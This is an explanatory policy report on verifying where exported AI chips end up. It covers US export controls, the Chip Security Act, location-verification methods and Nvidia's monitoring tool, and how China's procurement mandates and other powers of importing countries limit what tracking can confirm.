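# How importing countries' own controls limit what AI chip tracking can verify

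## Export controls on AI chips and the proposals to track them

AI chip tracking means checking, after a sale abroad, whether advanced AI chips are still in the place and with the holder that the exporting state authorised. The main exporting state is the United States, where the leading chip designers are based, and China is the country it most wants to keep the best chips from. Tracking is part of compute governance, which aims to oversee AI development by controlling or monitoring the chips and data centres it needs. Most tracking proposals describe what the exporting state does: it licenses a sale, records the buyer and checks later. The receiving country, which imports the chips to use them or pass them on, also has powers over them, and those powers affect how much the exporting state can find out.

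### From designer to user

An advanced AI chip is a processor built to do many multiplications at the same time, because neural networks' arithmetic consists mostly of multiplications. Most such chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first developed for drawing images. Developers train a large model on thousands of chips at once, so the chips also need fast memory and fast links to one another. Three Nvidia products come up often in the export debate: the H100, its successor the H200, and the newer Blackwell generation.

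Nvidia, AMD and a handful of other companies, mostly American, design such chips, and nearly all of them rely on one manufacturer, the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), whose most advanced factories are mainly in Taiwan. A government that wants to control the supply therefore has only a few firms to regulate. Washington claims authority even over chips that TSMC makes outside the United States, arguing that TSMC uses American technology to make them. Controls on manufacturing are still imperfect. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that favours tracking, points to an investigation of TSMC after some of its advanced chips were found inside the Ascend 910B, an AI processor from the Chinese company Huawei.

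Control gets weaker further down the supply chain. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes several routes to the customer. Some customers buy directly from Nvidia, some from server builders such as Super Micro, Dell or Lenovo, which mount the chips in complete machines, and others through distributors and resellers. The few big distributors, mainly TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics, seldom sell to the final customer. They supply resellers, which are numerous, mostly small and spread around the world. The last buyer may not be the user, since many data-centre companies buy chips to rent them out over the internet.

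Legal responsibility also weakens as chips are resold. Under current US rules, according to Avellar and Grunewald, Nvidia and the server builders are not liable for what happens after a distributor or reseller sells the chips on, unless they had "knowledge" that the reseller meant to divert them. Sellers must investigate warning signs in a transaction and may not avoid that duty by deliberately not looking. Foreign resellers are also liable. US officials can fine them on their own, but they generally need an extradition to put one on trial, and they may need an arrangement with a foreign company's government to inspect its records or warehouse.

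### Licences and the controls on China

Advanced AI chips are dual-use goods, meaning they have both civilian and military uses, and a state may license or forbid their export. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, administers these controls. When a rule requires a licence, the exporter tells BIS what it wants to ship, how much, to whom and for what purpose, and BIS officials approve the sale, refuse it or attach conditions. The licence requirement also extends to re-export, when someone ships the goods on to another country, and to transfers between parties within a foreign country. Diversion is the movement of an exported chip to a place, user or use that the exporting state did not authorise.

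BIS can look for diversion by sending officials on end-use checks, which are visits to confirm that the goods are where the buyer said they would be and that the buyer is using them as declared. It has little capacity for these checks. Avellar and Grunewald describe a small budget and outdated technology, and they doubt that even the $450 million the administration has requested for fiscal year 2027 would give BIS enough capacity. They therefore favour methods that private companies or accredited auditors could carry out alongside BIS.

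The controls on China began in October 2022, when BIS started to require licences for chips above certain performance thresholds and to presume refusal, which amounted to a ban. Nvidia designed slower versions that fell below the thresholds, and a year later BIS tightened them. Policy then loosened for older products. President Trump announced in December 2025 that he would allow sales of the H200, and in January 2026 BIS began to review applications for it case by case, though Beijing could also block the import. Blackwell chips, which are one generation newer, remain banned. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that by December 2026 Nvidia had stopped selling licensed H200s, though it had earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in China in the previous quarter.

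### Where a chip is, who controls it and what it computes

Avellar and Grunewald distinguish three kinds of verification. Location verification establishes where a chip is, user verification establishes who controls it, whether as owner or as a customer with remote access, and use verification establishes what it computes. Establishing one of these may not establish the others.

Suppose BIS licenses a thousand chips for a data centre in Malaysia whose owner declares that it will serve Malaysian businesses. A year later, all the chips are still in the building. An inspector could count them, and a nearby server could time their signed replies to confirm that they are not far away. But the owner has leased the whole installation to a company in Beijing, whose engineers log in remotely. The chips pass location verification but fail user verification. Outsiders also don't yet know whether the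 engineers are training a translation program or a weapons model, which use verification would need to establish.

At a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 3 December 2026, the chairman, Tim Scott, cited reports of Chinese developers using American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Whether renting out chips in this way breaks US law has depended on the terms of their sale, because export rules govern the movement of goods more readily than the renting of computing time. The Commerce Department moved to narrow that gap in November 2026 with rules on remote access (ABC News, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*). *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026) reports that the rules restrict exports to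 data centres that provide "significant volumes" of computing capacity to companies from countries under a US arms embargo, including China. The Commerce Secretary has wide discretion over which buyers will need extra safeguards (Wang, 2026, *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole*).

The available methods are better at finding chips than at identifying their users. Avellar and Grunewald rate the effectiveness of ten methods that could be in place within about a year. Of the six that check location, they rate three high (physical inspection, short-notice requests to send a chip back, and timed replies), two medium, and the checking of export documents lower. They rate both methods for identifying users, which rely on checking customers' backgrounds, as medium. Of the two methods for checking how chips are used, they rate one low and the other medium. These ratings are two researchers' judgements,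 not measured detection rates, but they help explain why lawmakers started with location.

### The Chip Security Act

Evidence of large-scale smuggling had built up by 2025. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* recounts a Financial Times investigation that traced $1 billion of Nvidia chips into China over three months, through Southeast Asian ports. Usually a shell company or distributor in a third country imports the chips legally, relabels them, ships them on and disappears. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in 2025 that there was no evidence of any diversion, but at the December 2026 hearing he told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

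The main legislative response is the Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced in May 2025. A week later, a group of eight House members led by Bill Huizenga, a Republican, and Bill Foster, a Democrat, introduced a similar bill. According to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025), the House bill would require chipmakers to build in location checks before export.

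The requirement became looser as the bill moved. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a marked-up text from July, extends the first deadline from 180 days to one year. It also changes the requirement that chips be "outfitted with" security mechanisms to one that they be "secured by" them, which leaves more room for measures outside the chip. That draft still names location verification. The March 2026 version, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems with the Chip Security Act* (2026), instead requires that a mechanism allow "reliable verification" that nobody has illegally diverted the chip to a destination of concern. Rehman disclaims any legal training, but the quoted provisions are clear enough on the main points.

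Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Secretary would have to require such a mechanism for every covered chip that a company exports, re-exports or transfers within a foreign country. The mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure. Periodic audits at the buyer's site would count, as would ping-based location verification, which calculates the farthest away a chip could be by timing its signed reply to a server at a known place. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) also lists companies' own declarations as an option. Commerce would choose the method and would need to require only one. The choice matters abroad because, unlike a declaration, which only has to be signed, an audit requires someone to enter a building in the receiving country.

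A second rule, due by the same deadline, would require companies to report to BIS whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has stayed out of forbidden destinations, or when they find signs of tampering. Commerce would have two years to assess stronger mechanisms and then up to two more to require them, but requiring them would be optional, since the text uses "may" where the 2025 bill used "shall". If the Act became law in December 2026, basic mechanisms would be due in December 2027 and the stronger ones might not arrive until the end of 2030. Commerce could also record where each advanced chip sold abroad is and who uses it, but would not have to. Rehman's objection to that is fair, because the compulsory part of the Act concerns the country a chip ends up in, so the leased data centre in Malaysia would pass.

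The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act on 26 March 2026 by 42 votes to none, according to American Compass, a policy group that backs it. Text dated 28 June and filed with the House Rules Committee (2026) keeps the one-year deadline and the diversion test. Supporters then sought to attach the bill to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. In July the Senate's managers included it in their package of amendments, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news report reposted by the Office of Senator Jim Banks. The package also included the AI Overwatch Act, which would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act, which concerns chipmaking machines. By mid-October the full House had passed its defence bill, but the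 Senate text available for comparison was still the Armed Services Committee's, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (2026).

Scott's position was the remaining uncertainty, since his committee oversees export controls in the Senate. On 3 December he signalled support for the chip bills for the first time, according to the Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal describes Scott as the last lawmaker whose approval the negotiators needed, as House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include all three bills. Inclusion therefore looked likely on 5 December 2026, but the negotiators had not published a final text and the Chip Security Act was not law.

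### The industry's objection

Chip companies have raised complaints about feasibility and sales. In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, and other trade bodies asked the House committee for a technical review before any legislation. In March 2026 the association called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But according to Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review interview, Foster said that Nvidia's representatives had discussed the technical questions with him and reacted, "yeah, of course we can do this." They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm the account.

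So the claim rests on the memory of one of the bill's sponsors, but other evidence also supports it. Transformer reports a successful demonstration of timed location checks on Nvidia's H100, and in December 2025 Nvidia announced a monitoring tool, Fleet Intelligence, that could indicate which country a customer's chips are in. Nvidia would not tell Reuters whether the tool could prevent smuggling. Faisal writes that at the end of November 2026 the company announced it would require its "neocloud" customers outside the United States (firms whose business is renting out AI chips) to use the tool. That requirement is hard to reconcile with the view that tracking is infeasible, at least for customers who keep the software running, though a smuggler has every reason to switch it off.

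The complaint about sales is harder to dismiss. Foreign customers may distrust a chip that reports to Washington, and Transformer notes the risk that a tracking mandate could push them towards Huawei, even though Huawei's products remain well behind in quality and scale. *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* describes a letter in which some companies reject the idea that the bill would hurt American sales abroad. Both sides are predicting how buyers and governments in other countries will behave. Beijing has already given some indication. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported in July that it had denounced the plan to put the three measures into the defence bill as a threat to global supply chains.

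A receiving government can limit US chip tracking in three ways. It can set buying rules that require its firms to prefer domestic chips or avoid American ones, which leaves fewer chips for any US scheme to track. It can approve or refuse both the import of chips that the US has already licensed and the entry of inspectors sent to check them. It can also choose which smuggling to punish, because a shipment that violates US export law may be legal in the country where it arrives.

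## How chip tracking works and what it needs from the receiving country

Every tracking method compares the exporter's record of a sale with evidence from the receiving country, such as a warehouse receipt, a serial number on a server or a timed signal from a chip. Buyers supply most of that evidence, and their government can often stop them from supplying it. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025, though nobody knows how much of the trade goes undetected. For example, finding 50,000 smuggled chips would imply a total of 100,000 if half the trade went undetected, or 500,000 if nine-tenths did.

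### Documents and registries

The least intrusive method is to check the paperwork. In Avellar and Grunewald's version, an auditor picks a random sample of chips and traces each one from the manufacturer to the building where it should be running. The auditor first checks that the export licence, purchase order, invoice and end-use statement agree on the parties, quantities and destination. The auditor then compares them with the carrier's tracking data, the bill of lading (the document that travels with a cargo and lists its contents) and the warehouse's record of what arrived.

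If the records match, the auditor has shown that several companies recorded a lawful delivery. The chips may still be somewhere else, because people can forge documents and hide who owns a company. Avellar and Grunewald expect the method to work only against smugglers of low or moderate sophistication. They would use it mainly to confirm that American companies and their foreign subsidiaries are not selling directly to forbidden customers, since the chips are much harder to trace once a foreign reseller owns them.

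Receiving countries also publish trade records that can help investigators detect smuggling. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz compared Chinese and Malaysian customs figures for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Large-scale smuggling would produce such a gap, but the $3.2 billion difference doesn't prove it, because two customs offices can attribute the same goods to different countries when the goods pass through a third. In *Covert Compute*, a report for the research group C4ADS, Kondi (2026) used Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company filings to identify three routes by which restricted Nvidia chips probably reach Chinese users. Investigators can collect this kind of evidence without entering a building,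 but they depend on the importing government continuing to publish its records, and Beijing has no obligation to help American investigators.

A chip registry would give auditors and inspectors a firmer record of which chips they should find. BIS would keep a central list of each chip's serial number, owner and, ideally, location, and companies would report every resale. The entries would only be declarations, so they could not establish where a chip is, but they could expose contradictions, such as two companies reporting that they hold the same chip.

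BIS has no such list today. Its licence applications and export filings show how many chips a customer has received over time, which may differ from the number on site. Its ordinary record-keeping rules do not require inventory logs. Pre-approved foreign data centres, called Data Center Validated End Users, are the exception and must keep logs and report twice a year. A registry that also covered sales between foreign companies would need reports from those companies and help from their governments. Avellar and Grunewald concede that such help may not be feasible in every country.

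### Inspections, video and returned chips

A visit to the data centre gives more direct evidence. Beforehand, the company sends the inspectors its export licence, a list of serial numbers, a plan of the server racks and the names of the staff who will accompany them. On site, the inspectors check the serial numbers of a random sample, test whether the equipment works and take photographs. A visit can be useful even without a good list. If the building is far too small to hold the chips that BIS believes are there, somebody has probably moved them.

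Labels are easier to fake than chips, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest confirming a chip's identity by attestation, in which the chip produces a proof of identity using a secret cryptographic key stored inside it. The chip must be running to do this. A successful inspection shows that the sampled chips were in the building that day. The owner has to let the inspectors in, and if they are American officials, the receiving government also has to admit them, because BIS has no power to enter premises abroad. Private auditors might meet less resistance, but the accreditation system that Avellar and Grunewald propose for them does not exist yet.

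Video can replace some visits. One version uses fixed cameras, each within view of another so that anyone who tampers with one appears on the other's recording. Each camera has a digital certificate to identify it and stamps its footage with the time and place. In the other version, the data centre's own staff walk around with a camera while an auditor gives unpredictable instructions, such as opening a particular rack or holding up a code. These precautions mainly guard against recorded or AI-generated footage. Avellar and Grunewald rate both versions medium, below a visit, because an auditor watching a screen has fewer ways to notice a fake. The buyer must install the cameras or provide the guides, and the receiving government must let an encrypted video stream of a data centre leave the country for a foreign auditor.

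In a third approach, BIS or an auditor selects serial numbers at random and tells the owners to send those chips to the nearest US embassy, consulate or commercial office within, say, 24 to 48 hours. Staff there check each chip and return it. The short deadline is the main safeguard, because an owner who has sold a chip to a distant country will struggle to get it back in time. It is much weaker if the chip is just across a border, since two days is long enough to drive it back.

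The burden on owners would probably be light, because data centres are used to replacing faulty chips. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, which replaced about 0.45 per cent of them a year because of faults. Embassies would need more preparation, including secure storage and training for staff to recognise replicas and transferred serial numbers. To limit the cost, Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few places with a high risk of diversion, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia. No American official would have to enter the data centre, but the host government would have to tolerate an embassy calling in privately owned equipment from local companies.

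### Timing a chip's reply

Ping-based location verification uses a signal instead of a visit to check where a chip is. A landmark, which is a server at a known location, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back. The landmark checks the signature, which shows that the right chip replied, and measures how long the exchange took. Since the number is different every time, nobody can record a reply in advance and play it back from somewhere else.

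The elapsed time limits how far away the chip can be. Light in a vacuum travels about 300,000 km per second, or 300 km per millisecond, and no signal travels faster. If the reply arrives *t* milliseconds after the landmark sent its number, the signal has covered at most 300*t* km. That journey was out and back, so the distance *d* to the chip is at most half of it:

*d* ≤ 300*t* / 2 = 150*t* km

Light in optical fibre moves at about two-thirds of that speed, which gives a tighter limit of 100*t* km. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an earlier study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), the think tank where Grunewald works, gives the equivalent figure of 200 km per millisecond of one-way travel. The vacuum figure is safer because signals sent by radio or satellite can travel faster than light does in fibre, but no signal can exceed the speed of light in a vacuum.

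Suppose a landmark in Singapore receives a chip's signed reply 5 milliseconds after sending a request. The chip is then within 750 km of the landmark, so it can't be in mainland China, whose nearest coast, on the island of Hainan, is nearly 2,000 km away. For a country as far from China as Singapore, this one measurement may be all that an export official needs.

A slow reply is much less informative. The time includes the chip's own processing and every network delay, so a reply after 40 milliseconds could come from a chip 6,000 km away or from one next door on a congested line. Internet traffic also takes detours. In an example from IAPS, data sent from Moscow to a server in New York passed through Stockholm and Munich and travelled 11,050 km, although Moscow and New York are about 7,500 km apart. If the reply took the same route back, the fibre formula would overstate the distance by 3,550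 km even without other delays. In IAPS's tests with real network timings, nearby machines often replied too slowly to prove they were nearby, perhaps in more than half of cases when the study used the cautious vacuum limit. Using several landmarks helps, because the chip must lie where all their circles overlap.

The method needs cooperation from the chip's owner and the receiving country, although Avellar and Grunewald class it as "not invasive", meaning that nobody has to enter the company's premises or see its confidential data. The chip needs suitable firmware (the built-in software that controls it), the owner must keep the checking software running, and the data centre's firewall and the country's networks must let the messages through. Landmarks also have to be close to the data centre. If the receiving government allowed none on its territory and the nearest foreign landmark were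 1,000 km away, that landmark could at best show that the chip was within 1,000 km of it.

Determined opponents can also attack the measurement by delaying replies to obscure a chip's position, using unusually fast connections to make it appear closer to an approved site than it would over ordinary ones, or taking over a landmark. Someone with physical access to the chip may also be able to extract its key. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose identifying chips by small physical differences in the hardware instead. Their prototype re-identified up to 100 per cent of chips in small-scale tests.

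How much these weaknesses matter depends on who is cheating. IAPS distinguishes companies that are very afraid of discovery, those that will spend heavily to cheat as long as nobody finds out, and those that do not mind being caught. A shell company usually belongs to the second group. A government that controls the local networks and openly objects to the tracking could belong to the third, and IAPS does not consider current timing methods secure against such an opponent.

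### Which side of the Hong Kong border

Precision becomes a problem where the allowed and forbidden places are close together. Hong Kong and the mainland city of Shenzhen are about 30 km apart. A signal from a landmark in Hong Kong to a chip in Shenzhen and back travels about 60 km further than a signal to a chip beside the landmark. That adds 0.2 milliseconds at the speed of light in a vacuum (300 km per millisecond) or 0.3 milliseconds in fibre (200 km per millisecond).

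A reply would prove that the chip was on the Hong Kong side only if it arrived in less than about 0.2 milliseconds, including the time the chip took to sign it. Ordinary processing and routing can easily take longer. If they bring the total to 1 millisecond for a chip in the building next to the landmark, the measurement shows only that the chip is within 150 km, or 100 km if the signal is assumed to travel at the speed of light in fibre. Either radius includes Shenzhen. Repeating the measurement and keeping the fastest reply removes some of the delay from random congestion, but not the fixed delays.

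Statistical methods can be more accurate. IAPS cites recent algorithms with a median error below 10 km when landmark coverage is excellent. But half of the errors are larger than the median, and the estimates depend on typical network delays, which an opponent can alter. IAPS also points out that researchers developed most of these schemes to catch cloud companies that quietly move customers' data abroad to save money. Such companies have much less reason to cheat than a chip smuggler does.

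The border matters in practice because about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong in November 2026, awaiting shipment to the mainland, according to a Reuters report cited in *Where Are the Chips Now?* (Crawford 2026). US export rules have treated Hong Kong as part of China since 2020, so moving a licensed chip across the border to its approved buyer does not necessarily break them. Whether a chip has crossed does show whether Beijing has let it in, but a timed signal would struggle to detect the crossing. Other borders are easier to check this way. Singapore and Kuala Lumpur, another pair that IAPS mentions, are about 300 km apart, so the timing difference is ten times as large, at 2 to 3 milliseconds.

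### Chips that cannot reply

The H200s in Hong Kong also illustrate a simpler limitation. A chip in a box has no power or network connection, so it cannot receive the landmark's number, sign it or send anything back. Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge that pings therefore give little information between export and installation, when shell companies relabel cargo and ship it on. The strictest option under the Chip Security Act would make a chip signal its location when it comes online, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), but this would not cover the time before that.

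Investigators have other tools for this period. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) quotes a Reuters report that US authorities secretly put tracking devices in selected shipments they thought likely to go to China. The devices need no permission from the receiving country, but a smuggler who finds one can remove it, and tracking a few targeted shipments reveals little about the rest. Inspecting a warehouse or requesting the return of a sampled chip would also work for unpowered chips, if somebody admits the inspector or sends the chip.

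When a chip doesn't respond, it is therefore hard to tell why. The chip may be in storage or awaiting repair, its owner may have blocked the tracking software, or it may be in a data centre deliberately cut off from the internet for security. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the Chip Security Act, presents periodic on-site audits as the alternative for these data centres. If a country keeps its most sensitive computing offline, checking those chips would then depend on inspections, the method that needs the most cooperation from the country's government.

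### Nvidia's tracking software

Nvidia's own tool, Fleet Intelligence, relies on the customer's cooperation at almost every step. In December 2025, Nvidia announced it as an "opt-in, customer-installed service" for monitoring the temperature, power use and faults of a fleet of chips. The software could read data but could not change how a chip worked, and Nvidia denied that its chips contained tracking hardware, kill switches or backdoors.

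The finished service uses a small program that the customer installs on each server. Nvidia explains that the program collects measurements from the chip, which the chip signs with a certificate stored on it. An Nvidia service compares the measurements with the expected values, daily or on demand, and returns a pass or a fail. This confirms that the chip is genuine and that nobody has altered its configuration, but it does not by itself establish the chip's location. Avellar and Grunewald report that Nvidia has been developing a method to do that based on the delay in communicating with its own servers.

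The service supports three generations of chips but offers attestation only on the newer two, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. The H200, the most advanced chip that the US government has been willing to license for China, belongs to the older Hopper generation, so the service can monitor it but not authenticate it. This may be a limitation of the software rather than the chip, since the H100 that passed the earlier timing demonstration is also a Hopper chip.

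Nvidia announced that the tool would become compulsory for neoclouds outside the United States and said it already covered more than 100,000 data-centre chips. Customers will use it to prove which chips they have and where they are for BIS audits, and Nvidia will continue to check customers' sites after delivery. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, notes that Bloomberg's reporters saw the requirement as a departure from Nvidia's past opposition to tighter controls. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, expects it to matter particularly to Nvidia's partners that do business in Malaysia and Singapore.

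The requirement gives Nvidia commercial leverage because a neocloud that refuses the software risks losing its supplier. Nvidia has less leverage over a company that bought its chips on the grey market (through resale outside authorised channels) and expects nothing further from Nvidia. The 100,000 monitored chips are also few compared with the estimated 450,000 that smugglers took into China in two years.

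### Finding out who uses the chips

Knowing where a chip is does not establish who controls it. Before a sale, exporters can run "know your customer" checks, in which they collect a buyer's ownership structure, directors and intended use and compare the names with US sanctions and export-control lists. Avellar and Grunewald propose making these checks more thorough in high-risk cases and having accredited auditors review them. The checks draw on company registers and annual reports in the buyer's country, which can be hard to obtain in some places, so the receiving government influences even checks that exporters carry out in the United States.

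After the sale, an auditor could measure how much computing a cloud company has provided to each customer. The auditor would multiply a chip's peak speed by the share of that speed in use, the number of seconds and the number of chips. If a customer rents 1,000 chips for 30 days, each with a peak speed of 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second and running at 40 per cent of it, the total is about 10<sup>24</sup> operations. The total would show whether a customer is renting enough computing to train a large model, but not what the model is for. The auditor would need the cloud company's allocation and billing records. A customer could also split its work among several companies to stay below a reporting threshold, so Avellar and Grunewald think cloud companies would have to share information with one another, which their governments would have to permit.

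### Comparing the methods

Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) made the most systematic comparison. Jacob Feldgoise, who wrote the CSET report with Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, told Tavenner in October 2026 that the team judged whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. They considered physical inspections, video, inventory software, geolocation and inspections of chips sent by post. Only physical inspections and pings met all four criteria. Every other method fell short on security, and some also fell short on accuracy or verifiability.

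CSET finds inspections by post insufficiently secure, whereas Avellar and Grunewald rate short-notice returns as highly effective, by which they mean difficult for state-linked buyers, shell companies and smuggling brokers alike to evade. CSET's caution seems justified, since Avellar and Grunewald themselves warn of replicas and swapped serial numbers. Their high rating for pings is also generous given the evasion methods they list.

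The CSET team then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, estimating for each what inspections and pings would cost and how many diverted chips they would find. Inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings. Avellar and Grunewald's figures also suggest that pings are cost-effective. They estimate that the firmware would cost less than $1 million to develop and the landmarks between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year. The upper figure is under 3 per cent of the $450 million that the administration requested for BIS. IAPS had earlier estimated that a software-only scheme would cost less than $1 million for set-up and several years of maintenance.

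How well the ranking applies to a particular country depends on what the scenarios assume about its government and buyers. The cost of a landmark network is largely fixed. If it costs $10 million a year and detects 1,000 diverted chips from the timing of their replies, each detection costs $10,000. If the new owners switch off the software on 900 of those chips, each remaining detection costs $100,000. A refused inspection, however, costs little, so a government that closes its data centres to inspectors may greatly reduce the number of detections while hardly changing the number per dollar. A comparison by cost alone could miss this effect.

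Pings and inspections also depend on each other. Feldgoise describes pings as a source of leads and recommends inspections to supplement them, especially to follow up on those leads. When a chip stops responding, someone has to find out whether it is broken, in storage or in another country. Pings can reduce the number of inspections BIS needs, but the remaining ones are at the sites that look most suspicious, where a buyer or government has the strongest reasons to refuse.

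### Six assumptions about the receiving country

The tracking proposals work best when six things are true of the receiving country. Their authors already acknowledge several of the difficulties.

1. The country wants the chips. An exporter can impose tracking as a condition of sale only on a buyer who would rather accept it than go without. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a paper for the Institute for Security and Technology, accept that selling H200s does not appear to have altered China's push to develop its own AI hardware and software, although they think the sales help Chinese developers in the short term.

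2. Licensed chips reach their users, who switch them on. Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge the gap in shipping and storage, but treat it mainly as a period when smugglers can act unseen. The chips in Hong Kong were waiting for Beijing's approval, which could keep them out of sight for much longer than a normal delivery.

3. Inspectors can get in. Avellar and Grunewald recognise that tracing chips through foreign companies may be impractical without formal cooperation between governments. Their procedure for an inspection nevertheless begins with the company's documents and takes entry to the country for granted.

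4. Buyers leave the tracking features running. IAPS is open about this: it lists blocking a chip's reports as a form of attack, and it describes location verification as a way for owners to make provable claims about their chips rather than as surveillance that works against their will. Avellar and Grunewald also say that most of their methods rely to some degree on trusting the exporter or the owner.

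5. Tracked chips make up most of the country's AI computing power. The tracked share is the fraction of that power which sits on chips an outside tracking scheme covers. If it is 20 per cent, even a perfect scheme says nothing about the other 80 per cent, which may consist of domestic chips, smuggled ones or imports from before tracking began. Avellar and Grunewald touch on the problem when they note that some dangerous uses, such as weapons development, may need little enough computing for a country to obtain it at home or from smugglers.

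6. A chip in the right place has the right user. Avellar and Grunewald avoid this mistake by treating location, user and use as separate questions, and Tang and Tran identify cloud access as an easy way round controls on the chips themselves. A scheme that only checks locations still depends on the assumption.

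## Procurement mandates that favour domestic chips

A procurement mandate is a government instruction to buy, or avoid, certain suppliers' chips. Chinese authorities have issued several since 2024, including published city targets and private notices to companies. These instructions undermine the assumption that tracked chips make up most of a country's AI computing power. When a data centre in Shanghai buys chips from Huawei instead of Nvidia, no American licence, registry or timing check covers those chips.

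### What Chinese authorities have told buyers

The publicly available instructions come from local governments. According to a summary by the metals-market news service SMM (2024), Shanghai's communications regulator and 11 other departments planned for domestic products to make up more than half of the computing chips in the city's new AI computing centres by 2025. The Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *上海市关于促进智算云产业创新发展的实施意见（2025-2027 年）* (2025), a three-year plan for AI cloud computing, later set a broader target, calling for more than 70 per cent of Shanghai's AI computing power to be "self-controllable" by 2027. Chinese officials use that term for technology that does not depend on foreign suppliers.

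The evidence that the 50 per cent quota became compulsory nationwide is much weaker. PC Gamer's *China has reportedly told its data center operators to source more than* repeats the claim from the South China Morning Post, which attributed it to one unnamed adviser in the data-centre industry.

In August 2025 the target was a single product, the H20, which Nvidia had designed for China to comply with US limits. It has about 15 per cent of the H200's arithmetic speed but fast memory. Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reports that over the previous few weeks authorities had sent notices to a range of companies discouraging use of the H20, most strongly for government or national security work. The notices came soon after China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over the chip's security. This account also relies on unnamed people,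 and it describes advice rather than a ban.

A stricter instruction followed in the autumn. Reuters' *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centers, sources say* (2025) reported on 5 November that regulators had told new data-centre projects with any state funding to use only domestic AI chips. Projects less than 30 per cent complete had to remove installed foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them. Officials would decide case by case on more advanced projects. The order covered the H20, as well as the H200 and the B200, a Blackwell chip. US law barred the H200 and B200 from China at the time, but both were widely available there on the grey market, so Beijing was also telling builders to remove smuggled chips.

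Reuters's two unnamed sources did not identify the regulators and said it was unclear whether the order applied nationwide. A nationwide order could have a wide effect, because most Chinese data centres have received state funding. Reuters counted more than $100 billion of it for AI data centres since 2021. One source said a project in a north-western province that had planned to use Nvidia chips was on hold. Later that month, The Information reported that regulators had barred ByteDance, which created TikTok, from using Nvidia chips in new data centres.

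Officials have also made domestic chips cheaper to run. 3DTested's *China starts list of government-approved AI hardware suppliers* describes a 50 per cent electricity discount for large data centres that use Chinese chips, and a list of approved suppliers that includes Huawei and its smaller rival Cambricon but not Nvidia.

Beijing has been more lenient about training than about inference, in which the finished model responds to users and Chinese chips compete better. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown silicon suppliers gain traction as Nvidia struggles* reports that China had to roll back demands that developers use domestic chips for training. While Beijing was deciding whether to admit Nvidia's H200, officials considered requiring anyone who bought H200s to also buy a set percentage of domestic chips, according to The Decoder's *China reportedly tightens Nvidia H200 restrictions, limits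 purchases to special cases*. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Acceleration or Autonomy?* also describes this quota as an option that Beijing was exploring.

By July 2026 the division of labour between foreign and domestic chips was more explicit. Trivium China's *Beijing rations Nvidia H200 chips to its top AI firms* (2026) relays a report that the largest AI companies could buy fewer than 200,000 H200s in total, for training only, and would use Chinese processors for inference. Trivium, a consultancy, said it would not consider the deal final until the chips were paid for and delivered.

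### The position in late 2026

It is hard to tell which of these instructions still applied in December 2026, because officials gave the national ones to companies privately and could change them the same way. The general pressure had continued. In July, *China chip substitution accelerates as chill effect looms* (Liu, 2026) cited market sources who described direct pressure from Beijing on AI companies to use more local chips. In August, TrendForce forecast in *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026) that domestic products would take nearly 90 per cent of the country's high-end AI chip market in 2026. In December 2025, it had forecast about half, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*.

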